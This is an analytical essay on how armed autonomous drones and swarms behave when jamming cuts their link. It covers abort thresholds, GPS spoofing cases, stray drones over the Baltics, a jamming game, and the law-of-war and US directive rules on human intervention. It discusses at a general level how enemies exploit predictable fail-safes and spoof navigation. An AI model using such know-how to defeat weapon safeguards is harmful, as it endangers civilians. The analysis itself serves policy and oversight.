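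A good default for an armed swarm would be to lose permission to attack, but not permission to search, when the link is lost. A human would decide on any strike that followed. The drawback is delay. A drone that has to fly back 10 kilometres at 40 metres per second needs more than four minutes, and a vehicle may have moved by then.

The proposal does not guarantee this restraint, because a commander could also load "destroy the target" as a key task. Corbett acknowledges that using lethal force without explicit human approval remains contested, and points to existing policy for such cases. He also writes that the necessary technology exists, but that no single military drone has all of it. Even a drone that did would have only a list of tasks, whereas a soldier who knows what the commander wants can work out what to do in a situation nobody planned for.

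### The trial at Karlskoga

In January 2026, a drone chose and bombed a target by itself at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, during BAE Systems Bofors' Winter Demo 2026 (Scaleout, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*). According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), the ALMA drone, made by BAE Systems and running Scaleout's software, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits and started the mission. The drone also relied on a map drawn by humans, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). A standby pilot did not need to intervene, and the drone kept its data link throughout, so the test did not show how it would behave under real jamming.

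According to Scaleout, the software scores every detected object on factors such as its type, the number of sightings and the confidence of recognition. It updates the ranking throughout the flight, so the drone can switch to a more valuable target without human approval. If the chosen target disappears, the drone flies to the target's last known position and keeps looking. It starts its final pursuit once it recognises a target there with enough confidence.

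The humans had therefore approved a set of limits, and the software picked the vehicle. The risk of a wrong choice depends heavily on how tightly people draw those limits. If the approved area covers only a military compound, the software has few chances to pick the wrong target, but if it includes a public road, a civilian lorry could pass in front of the camera every few minutes.

Scaleout lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as its target types. The published accounts don't explain whether the armoured engineering vehicle stood in for one of these, though it may have. Scaleout also records how long ago the drone last saw its target, which helps determine whether to continue, but doesn't give the time limit after which the drone would abort. Neither Scaleout nor InternetUA describes a run in which the drone had to reject a target, such as a suitable vehicle parked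 just outside the line. A buyer would learn more about the abort conditions from that test than from another successful strike.

### Twelve minutes

An operator approves a military vehicle as a target 12 minutes before impact, when the drone is 28.8 kilometres away. Two minutes later, jamming cuts the link permanently. Before launch, the crew loaded an area limit, a time window and a rule to break off the attack if the drone detects civilians. The table shows four changes that could follow the loss of the link, each on a separate flight.

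| What changes | Condition that applies | Does the drone break off? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle leaves the approved area | Area limit | Yes, if the calculated positions are accurate |
| A headwind delays the drone until the window has closed | Time window | Yes |
| Civilians gather around the vehicle | Civilian detection | Only if the camera sees them and the software recognises them |
| A ceasefire begins | None | No |

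If the vehicle drives away five minutes after approval, the drone is still almost 17 kilometres away and cannot detect the departure. On arrival it will detect that the vehicle is gone, unless a similar one has parked in the same place. The drone may then attack the new vehicle, because it is inside the area and of a permitted type.

The drone does not detect the ceasefire because nothing in its camera picture changes. If the two sides had agreed before launch to stop shooting at 18:00, the crew could have set the time window to close at 17:59. They cannot do this for a ceasefire reached while the drone is in the air. The same problem arises if headquarters learns during those 12 minutes that its own troops have captured the vehicle.

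### Breaking off when civilians appear

Software on the drone can react much faster than a distant operator. In the earlier example of a 30-second final run, the operator could save people only if they appeared in the first 10 seconds. Software that needed one second to confirm a detection could turn the drone away if they appeared in the first 25.

But the drone has to be close enough to see people. From 1 kilometre away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers about 1,150 metres of ground, so a person 1.7 metres tall is about three pixels high. At 200 metres, where the drone has one second left before its point of no return, the same person is about 14 pixels high. A zoom lens makes people larger but shows less of the area around the target.

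The software also has to distinguish civilians from soldiers, because a rule to abort whenever people are near the target would cancel most attacks on a vehicle with its crew standing beside it. Clothing and weapons can help tell them apart, but few of these details are visible when a person is only 14 pixels high in the image.

The following figures are hypothetical and show how such a detector behaves. A force plans 200 attacks, and civilians are present at 10 of them. The detector recognises civilians in 90% of the attacks where they are present and raises a false alarm in 10% of the attacks where they are not.

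- **Correct aborts:** 10 × 0.9 = 9
- **Misses:** 10 × 0.1 = 1
- **Needless aborts:** 190 × 0.1 = 19

The detector is right nine times out of ten, but only 9 of the 28 aborts are correct because attacks without civilians are far more common. In a town where civilians are present at 100 of the 200 targets, the same detector would produce 90 correct aborts, 10 needless aborts and 10 misses, so ten times as many attacks would go ahead with civilians present.

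The detector gives each scene a score, and the drone breaks off the attack if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold saves more civilians but also cancels more legitimate attacks. The table applies assumed rates for three threshold settings to the original 200 attacks.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct aborts | Misses | Needless aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
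| High | 60% | 2% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Low | 99% | 40% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 76 |

Moving from the high to the medium setting prevents three attacks on places where civilians are present but causes about 15 more needless aborts, or five for each attack prevented. Moving from medium to low causes about 63 more needless aborts for each attack prevented.

Engineering tests cannot determine which of these drawbacks to accept. If nobody else chooses the threshold, the developer does, because the software cannot run without one. A commander who answers for the attack is better placed to choose, using error rates the developer has measured in similar conditions. Scaleout already lets crews configure how the drone ranks targets for each mission, so adding a threshold to the mission plan should be technically easy. Pixel Magazine warns that an adjustable setting now separates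 an assistance system from an autonomous weapon.

Whoever sets the threshold will probably feel pressure to raise it, because crews notice the 19 attacks that their drones abandoned for no reason. If the link is down, they may never learn about the one that should have stopped.

### Fog, snow and unfamiliar scenes

Published field results provide far less data than these calculations require. Scaleout reports that heavy fog at Karlskoga challenged its detection models. It measured the accuracy of its position estimates and a processing delay of about 30 milliseconds, but reports no detection or false-alarm rate and no tests with smoke, decoys or civilians. Holtmann, a participant in Swiss trials in December 2025, told Janes that patchy backgrounds of snow and mountain caused many difficulties for target recognition. This fits the experience of the Ukrainian drone commander whose targets had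 to stand out clearly from their surroundings.

Poor visibility can trigger one abort condition and prevent another from working. Smoke over a vehicle lowers the recognition score, so a minimum-confidence rule stops the attack, but smoke over people beside the vehicle hides them from the civilian detector, so the attack goes ahead. Designers can correct this by requiring a clear view of the ground around the target before the drone may attack, instead of treating the absence of detected civilians as proof that nobody is there. A convincing decoy defeats the minimum-confidence rule because it gets a high recognition score.

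Scaleout expects arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target to degrade a recognition model over time. Its remedy is federated learning, in which ground stations retrain the model on local data and share only the changes, so that one unit's experience improves recognition for all of them. Pixel Magazine describes the aim as a model that can adapt from desert to city within a day's operations. But retraining changes the error rates on which the commander based the threshold. The same threshold that produced 10% false alarms with the morning's version could produce 5% or 20% with the evening's, and could miss more or fewer civilians. Each update therefore needs a new test before the drones fly with it.

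## How an enemy can exploit predictable safe behaviour

A drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact protects people near the target, but an enemy who knows this can stop the attack by jamming the link. Each lost-link response gives the enemy a different advantage.

### What each default gives away

If jamming makes the drone stop its attack, the jammer creates a protected zone for as long as it transmits. The size of the zone depends on the radio link. In the earlier example, the jammer overpowered an ordinary link from 8.4 kilometres away, but a link with 30 dB of processing gain failed only within 1 kilometre of the jammer.

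A drone that flies straight home reveals the direction of the people who launched it. An enemy who tracks it for a few kilometres can extend its path on a map and search along that line for the launch site. An enemy who can also falsify satellite navigation signals may be able to lead the drone somewhere else and capture it.

A drone that holds by circling is an easy target. At 40 metres per second and a radius of 300 metres, it passes the same point every 47 seconds, so a gunner who misses the first time gets about a dozen more chances in ten minutes.

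An enemy that captures a drone after it lands can examine the radio and guidance computer, and may be able to extract the software that contains the drone's abort conditions. It can then use that software to predict how the other drones will behave.

If a drone self-destructs when it loses contact, jamming becomes a cheap way to destroy it. Suppose 40 drones cost $50,000 each and all self-destruct after losing contact. A single jammer could then destroy $2 million worth of weapons. A delay before self-destruction protects the drones from short interruptions, but an enemy can outlast it by continuing to jam.

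### Steering a drone with false satellite signals

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested whether it could take control of a drone using false GPS signals. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an $80,000 unmanned helicopter of a type used by police. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the false signals made the helicopter appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Humphreys said that a safety pilot took over when the helicopter was about 10 feet (3 metres) above the ground.

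The helicopter's receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others. The check failed because the forged signals were all consistent with one another.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as an "unprotected" drone in ideal conditions, while Shepard and colleagues say it was in the configuration sold to customers. Both could be accurate if the standard model had no protection against spoofing. The team found it much easier to crash a drone than to steer it precisely.

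A later paper from the same group, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), supports this. It counts a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually control the drone's estimates of its position and speed. In a field test, the team gained rudimentary control of an unmanned helicopter, but the navigation errors then made it crash. A crash may be enough for an enemy who only wants to stop an attack, though a live warhead would come down with the drone.

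Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, studied how to defend an airport or military base against drones. Jamming often makes a consumer drone hover or land, which leaves any explosives it carries inside the protected area, so the researchers wanted to push the drone out instead. They criticised the 2014 work for ignoring the fail-safe modes that real drones enter when satellite navigation fails, and for producing movements too unpredictable to use near buildings.

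Researchers tested four popular drone models in field experiments and simulations and found a way to steer each of them. The most accurately controlled model flew within 3 degrees of the intended direction, and the least accurately controlled within 20 degrees. Three of the models automatically resumed satellite navigation when a signal returned, even if the signal was forged. The fourth stayed in its fail-safe mode, where false signals had no effect, so the researchers could steer it only before the fail-safe triggered.

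This is good evidence for Oktenli's rule that a drone should lose permissions quickly and regain them slowly. The makers designed the automatic recovery for a drone that loses its signal between tall buildings, where a returning signal is normally real. The results apply most directly to attack drones built from civilian parts. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, and a drone that navigates by camera may not use satellite signals at all.

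### The American drone in Iran

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that had been on a mission for the CIA. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then supplied false coordinates so that it landed in Iran at what it calculated to be its home base in Afghanistan. He said the underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres. He also said that Iran had developed the technique by studying less advanced American drones it had captured or shot down.

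The US said the drone had malfunctioned. ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying there was no indication of "hostile activity of any kind". Military officials told Good Morning America that the drone had been flying over western Afghanistan and glided into Iran.

Dawn (2011) reports that a key reason US officials suspected a malfunction was that the drone did not fly home, as it would have done automatically if jamming had cut its link. This is a good argument against jamming alone, but not against Iran's claim that false signals diverted the drone as it tried to fly home.

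A stronger objection is that the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS, which is why Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". They add that some experts thought the method could have worked if the drone switched to civilian signals whenever the military ones were jammed.

The distance is consistent with the American account. Iran said the drone came down at Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside the country, and industry insiders put its cruising height at around 15 kilometres. To glide that far from the border, it would have had to travel 15 kilometres forward for every kilometre of descent, which is plausible for an aircraft with long wings. The small amount of visible damage is harder to explain, though US officials disputed that the drone had landed intact.

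Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Even if Iran's account is false, a drone with a predictable route home and a navigation system that accepts forged signals could be captured this way. A captured drone can also give an enemy sensitive data if a safeguard fails. Iran's Fars news agency reported that this drone was supposed to destroy its sensitive data automatically after a malfunction but did not.

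### Attack drones that crossed borders

In August 2025 a drone came down in Estonia. The head of the country's security service said it might be a Ukrainian drone aimed at Russia and diverted by Russian electronic warfare, though he called the data very preliminary, according to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). Such incidents became frequent in 2026, when Ukraine was attacking Russia's Baltic ports.

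Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026) lists crashes in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland from 23 March onwards. One drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station on 25 March. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that two drones hit an oil depot 40 kilometres inside Latvia on 7 May and damaged four empty tanks. Nobody was hurt, but the defence minister resigned, followed by the prime minister. Twelve days later a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Sytas and Golubkova report that when more drones strayed into the region in November, the authorities told people in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000, to take shelter.

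The origin of many of these drones is well established. Ukraine acknowledged sending the two that hit the Latvian depot, and a Finnish investigation found that all four drones that entered Finland in the spring came from Ukraine, according to BlackSeaNews, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) reports that Finnish prosecutors have since closed their cases.

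The cause is less certain. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that hit Latvia, and a ministry spokesman claimed to have intelligence of this. Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) also quotes a senior Swedish military source who says Ukraine flew its drones close to the Baltic border on purpose, because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. An Estonian defence ministry adviser said only that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia's propaganda* (2026).

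Russian electronic warfare is the most likely cause of most of these incidents, but ordinary jamming could have caused them without anyone choosing where the drones went. After 800 kilometres, a heading error of 2 degrees puts a drone about 28 kilometres off course, which is enough to cross a border near its target. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that only a relatively small number of the hundreds of Ukrainian drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed. LRT (2026) reports that Russian combat drones had also crashed in the Baltic states earlier, after Ukrainian defences pushed them off course.

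Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that Estonian prosecutors could not establish where the drone came from or exactly what happened to it, because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it. A self-destruct mechanism could create the same difficulty for investigators.

Estonia's defence minister nevertheless wants Ukraine to build such mechanisms into its drones, so that a drone that leaves its course is destroyed remotely or automatically, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). Remote destruction needs a working link. The automatic mechanism works only if the drone's position data is reliable, because a drone receiving false coordinates may calculate that it is on course while it crosses a border. The cross-check against camera images described earlier would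 help, although over the sea the camera has little to match.

These incidents also suggest that an enemy can exploit a drone that continues its mission whatever happens. A drone that carries on with a false position may attack something in the wrong country.

### Pulsed jamming and forged stop orders

An enemy may not have to jam continuously. Oktenli writes in his Modern War Institute article that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If one good signal restores a drone's permission to attack, the enemy can influence when the drone is allowed to attack by switching the jammer on and off.

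His remedy of slow recovery prevents this but has its own drawback. Suppose a drone loses permission to attack as soon as a required check fails, and regains it only after 20 seconds of uninterrupted good evidence. One second of interference in every 20 would then keep it from attacking, even though the jammer would be transmitting only 5% of the time. That may be acceptable near civilians. Elsewhere, the designer could make the drone tolerate short interruptions before it loses permission, which would force the enemy to transmit for longer and make the jammer easier to find.

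Forging a stop order would take even fewer resources than pulsed jamming, but the digital signatures described earlier are a strong defence against it. The Hoover Institution note proposes quantum key distribution, which lets both ends of a link detect interference with the exchange of a secret key. Its use through open air has been mainly experimental. Neither method makes a real order easier to receive through jamming.

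### A game between the jammer and the drone

A simple game shows when it makes sense for a drone to stop. The attacker decides before launch whether the drone will stop or continue if it loses contact. The defender, who protects the target, decides whether to jam. The payoffs below are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- A justified strike is worth 10 to the attacker.
- In one attack out of ten, something changes after launch that would make a human call it off. If the strike goes ahead anyway, it costs the attacker 30.
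- Any strike costs the defender 10, and jamming costs the defender 2, because it blocks the defender's own radios and reveals the jammer.
- Without jamming, the operator always aborts in time. With jamming, no order gets through, but a drone set to continue still hits.

Without jamming, nine in ten attacks go ahead, so the average result is 9 for the attacker and −9 for the defender. If the defender jams and the drone continues, the attacker's average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.

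| | Drone stops if cut off | Drone continues if cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Defender does not jam | Attacker 9, defender −9 | Attacker 9, defender −9 |
| Defender jams | Attacker 0, defender −2 | Attacker 6, defender −12 |

With these numbers, the attacker should choose to continue, because continuing is never worse than stopping and is better under jamming. A defender who knows this should not jam, because jamming would reduce the defender's payoff by 2 and prevent the operator from calling off the tenth attack.

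If the harm from a mistaken strike is 200 instead of 30, continuing under jamming is worth 9 − 20 = −11, so the attacker should stop. The defender then gains 7 by jamming, and the drone achieves nothing. The attacker's choice changes when the harm reaches 90, or nine times the value of a justified strike. The harm could easily be below 90 for a lone vehicle in a desert and above 90 for a vehicle outside a block of flats.

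An attacker might try to deter jamming by setting its drones to continue without a link and making sure the enemy knew. In theory this works even when the harm is 200, since the defender would still lose more by jamming. But hills and faults also cut links, and the defender may already be jamming to stop other drones. If the link failed in more than 45% of attacks, the attacker would do worse than with a drone that always stopped when it lost the link. Even at much lower failure rates, the policy would cause mistaken strikes, and an enemy who expected the attacker to be blamed for them might have a reason to jam.

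The second change gives the drone a useful task when it is not allowed to attack, such as observing the target and carrying the information back. Suppose this partial fallback is worth 4 to the attacker and −4 to the defender.

| If the defender jams | Attacker's result if the drone holds back | Attacker's result if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 30, no fallback | 0 | 6 |
| Harm of 200, no fallback | 0 | −11 |
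| Harm of 30, with fallback | 4 | 6 |
| Harm of 200, with fallback | 4 | −11 |

The attacker should now hold back once the harm exceeds 50 instead of 90. The defender still gains from jamming a drone that holds back, but the gain falls from 7 to 3. If the fallback reduced the defender's payoff by more than 7, jamming would not be worthwhile.

### Do safe defaults create sanctuaries?

Critics of safe defaults argue that an enemy who knows that jamming stops attacks will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli accepts that an enemy would try this, but replies that the enemy is already attacking communications, navigation and sensors. He argues that leaving a drone's permissions unchanged would not defeat that interference and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

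He proposes that designers decide before the mission what a drone that has lost permission to attack may still do, such as navigate, observe or move to a better position. This is the partial fallback in the game, and it can make a sanctuary less useful. A jammer has to transmit to work, so a drone that stays nearby can help find it. According to the Hoover Institution note, existing electronic-warfare sensors can identify strong sources of interference. The drone could carry the jammer's location out of the jammed area, and a human could then decide whether to attack it with another weapon.

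As with Corbett's search drones, the drawback is delay, because a missile launcher may fire and drive away before the report arrives. Oktenli therefore accepts that drones could still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside for others. The game supports an exception where a mistaken strike would do little harm, such as one on an incoming drone over empty land. The exception is hard to justify for a vehicle in a town, where the sensors may agree on the type of vehicle without detecting the people behind it.

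An enemy who is safe from one kind of drone may still be exposed to other weapons, such as artillery or a drone controlled by cable. Where the attacker has neither, stopping puts it at a real military disadvantage, and the people who set the default should weigh that against the harm they expect from mistaken strikes.

### Making the default harder to exploit

Varied return routes make ambushes and tracking less effective. Crews could load several approved routes and let the software choose one at random when the link fails. With four equally likely holding areas, an enemy with one gun crew would cover the right one a quarter of the time on average. A route could also lead first to a point well away from the launch site, so that the drone's track would not lead to the launch crew. But planners would have to keep every possible route clear of other aircraft, and the longer routes would use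 more battery.

Shepard and colleagues argue that a drone able to detect spoofing and fall back on other sensors would be significantly harder to capture, though they warn that no defence is foolproof. Cameras already provide some navigation without satellites. The Hoover Institution note also describes sensors, still under development, that compare tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field or gravity with a stored map. Navigating without satellites protects a return flight or a recall, but it doesn't affect the protected zone around a jammer, because that zone depends on the command link.

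Keeping the default secret is easy and probably works for a while, but an enemy who jams a dozen drones and sees all of them turn back will soon work out the rule, and may learn the details from a captured drone. Secrecy is more useful for information that changes with each mission, such as the chosen holding area, than for a rule built into thousands of identical drones. Designers of secure radios similarly assume that the enemy knows how the system works but not the current key.

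Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the default is safe. Oktenli wants lawyers and commanders to see, before a weapon enters service, which evidence each permission depends on. Reviewers with security clearance could do this in secret, but independent researchers, legislators and neighbouring countries would have to take a government's word that its drones stop when they lose contact. Bomb-disposal teams abroad would also lack the fuze details they need.

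Governments could publish the general rule, for example that a drone loses permission to attack when it loses contact and that its fuze loses power within a stated time. They could keep routes, holding areas and exact thresholds secret, while giving cleared testers full access to them. An enemy would learn little from the published rule that it could not find out by jamming a few drones.

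## What the law and military policy require

The law of war has included a duty to call off attacks since 1977. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

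### Who has to notice?

The article does not say to whom the problem must become apparent. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies the duty to people who plan and order attacks, but above all to those who carry them out. In its example, an airman ordered to fire on troops on a road finds only children going to school and must hold fire. Under the commentary, attackers who cannot see the target should be even more cautious. On that reading, an operator whose video has frozen but whose command link still works has more reason to abort.

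Britain reads the duty more narrowly. When it ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Under this reading, a soldier who sees a family arrive at the target but has no authority over the drone would have no such duty. An operator would also have no duty once jamming cuts the command link, because the operator could no longer cancel or suspend the attack.

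Software that detects civilians complicates this, because the drone may register a change that no human knows about. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not of weapons. If a drone that has lost contact detects civilians, their presence would therefore not be apparent to anyone in the legal sense. But this should not protect a commander who launches a drone set to attack even if it detects civilians, because the commander made that choice before launch, when the other duties of precaution applied.

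### Does jamming excuse the attacker?

Other parts of Article 57 require only what is feasible. For example, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. The clause on cancelling attacks has no such qualification, so under a literal reading, an attacker would breach it whenever a jammed drone hit people the operator had already seen and tried to spare.

Rule 19 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes the missing word "feasible", requiring each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Britain's phrase "practical possibility" has much the same effect. Limiting the duty to what is feasible is the more convincing reading, because an operator who sends the abort order at once but is blocked by a jammer could not have acted any better.

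However, the excuse covers only the moment when the order fails to arrive. An attacker who expects jamming near the target knows before launch that an abort may be impossible, and Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired, yet states do not treat shells as unlawful for that reason. It is therefore fair to ask why a drone that has lost communications should meet a higher standard. The best answer is that the drone may fly for much longer after the last human check than a shell does.

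Suppose groups of civilians arrive near a target at random, on average once an hour. If nobody can stop the weapon for *t* hours, the chance that at least one group arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−t).

| Weapon | Time during which nobody can stop it | Chance that civilians arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a link until its final run | 30 seconds | 0.8% |
| Artillery shell | 40 seconds | 1.1% |
| Drone that loses its link 10 minutes before impact | 10 minutes | 15% |
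| One-way drone with no receiver | 2 hours | 86% |

The rate is invented, and it would be far lower at a remote radar site. The table also does not account for shells missing more often than guided drones. But the comparison with shells works only for drones that lose contact late.

Whether the attack is lawful also depends on what other weapons the attacker has. If a cable-controlled drone could hit the same vehicle beside a busy road, it is hard to argue that an attacker who chose a drone that would probably lose its link took all feasible precautions. If no other weapon can reach the target, the attack may still be lawful, but the attacker has to account for the likely loss of control when estimating civilian harm.

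The ICRC comes closest to making the ability to intervene a general requirement. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it calls for new rules that include effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". This call for new rules suggests that it does not consider the existing ones clear enough. Neither Britain nor the United States rules out weapons that humans control only through choices made before launch.

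### Two versions of the American directive

Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed public rules on what an American weapon should do when it loses contact. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012, made administrative changes in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. One sentence in the 2012 text covered jamming without naming it. The department required designers of semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In those conditions, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised human had not already selected.

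The 2023 text does not contain that sentence. The table compares this sentence and the other clauses that matter most for a drone that has lost its link.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an attack | A timeframe | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
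| A weapon that cannot keep to its limits | Terminates the attack or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Terminates the attack or "obtains" operator input before continuing |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Assumed enemy | Adaptive | Adaptive, and using realistic countermeasures |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms on the spot | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
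| Urgent waiver of senior review | Three officials request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials can request it, and the clause makes no exception for the legal review |

The missing sentence gave only limited protection. It let a drone finish an attack on a target that a human had already chosen, so it would not have protected anyone who walked up to that target after the link failed. It also may not have covered loitering munitions, because the 2012 text lists munitions separately from platforms. A weapon that did not meet the condition could still enter service if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

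The 2023 text has a similar effect indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to pick new targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs review. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the former official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, interprets the clause to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. Its notes on the main changes do not mention the missing sentence.

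The difference lies in the word "intended". Suppose the link fails, smoke hides the approved truck and the drone attacks the wrong one, as could happen in Oktenli's example. Nobody intended the drone to choose its own target, so the weapon could still count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. The designer would have only a general duty to minimise failures, whereas the 2012 sentence required the designer to prevent that particular behaviour.

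Both versions of the directive allow a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but the 2012 text did not define the term. The Department of Defense now limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general type, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this the directive's most significant clarification. An operator who sends a swarm to destroy any missile launcher it finds has not selected a specific target group, so that swarm is an autonomous weapon.

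### Terminate or obtain input

The 2023 change from "seek" to "obtain" matters under jamming. A drone that runs out of time while cut off can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives. Because it cannot obtain input through a jammed link, the 2023 wording requires it to terminate the attack.

The clause applies only when the weapon cannot complete the attack within its limits, so losing the link does not by itself trigger it. A jammed drone that is inside its permitted area and has 10 minutes left can continue the attack. The directive allows but does not require commanders to make a working link one of the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", in which case losing the link would end the attack.

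Other changes weaken the text. Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Human Rights Watch, in a review written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, counts six uses of the new phrase. It also objects that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control", including a duty to minimise failures that could let unauthorised parties take over a weapon. An official said the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment. The 2023 text still requires designers to consider unauthorised interference, so the deletion probably matters more as a sign of the American position in treaty talks than as a change for engineers.

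The directive's definition of failure now adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but a manufacturer could cite it to defend a drone that continues when jammed, arguing that stopping every time would be too cautious.

### Stopping a supervised weapon during a failure

The directive's strongest language about live intervention is in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such a weapon chooses its own targets, but its design must let operators stop an attack, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before damage becomes unacceptable. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of such failures. Together, the two definitions mean that operators must be able to stop the weapon while an enemy is jamming it.

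Both definitions were already in the 2012 text, but they were easier to satisfy then. The supervised weapons exempt from senior review defended crewed bases and platforms, and Scharre explains that people close by could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. Jamming cannot prevent a manual shutdown. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to networked weapons with nobody beside them, and to weapons defending drones and uncrewed ships. Operators of those weapons may have only a radio link to them.

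Suppose ten interceptor drones escort a swarm of 40. They choose and attack hostile drones themselves, and an operator can veto an attack by radio unless an enemy jams the signal. On the plain reading, these interceptors do not meet the definition, so they lose the exemption and need senior review.

A manufacturer could correctly reply that the definition concerns design, that the interceptors have a radio and an abort function, and that no designer can guarantee either will survive every failure. But if any radio were enough to meet the definition, its words about failure would add almost nothing. A workable test would be whether the operator can still stop the weapon despite the "realistic and practicable countermeasures" that designers must expect under the directive.

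Permission to attack that expires unless renewed could pass that test, because jamming would block the renewal and end the interceptors' attacks. A system that keeps attacking until it receives a stop order would fail, because jamming could block the order. But with expiring permission, the enemy can stop the escort's attacks by jamming it, which could make the whole swarm easier to shoot down.

The exemption may also be wider than its drafters intended. When supervised weapons defend crewed bases or platforms, the exemption covers only local defence against urgent or mass attacks. Scharre points out that this restriction does not apply to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. An escort drone could therefore attack a radar or jammer on the ground to protect the swarm, and its owner could argue that no senior review was necessary. The exemption requires the targets to be equipment rather than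 people, although a jammer truck usually has a crew.

The rule's clearest requirement for live intervention applies mainly to defensive weapons. An attack swarm that hits only targets an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review and does not have to meet the condition about stopping during a failure. A swarm that picks its own ground targets during an offensive needs the review whether or not anyone can stop it.

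It is hard to tell how much the review matters in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces legislative text that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. This requirement would not cover weapons that avoided review because someone had classed them as semi-autonomous.

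### What testers have to check

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. They must also measure how quickly a system responds to its user, which for a drone could include how long it takes to turn away after an abort order. After a system enters service, testers support monitoring tools such as automatic disengagement and a return to "safer modes".

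These requirements are useful, but the manual's procedures do not include a specific test of cutting the link during an attack. A test team could add one under the general duty to test in realistic conditions and explore failures, but could also leave it out.

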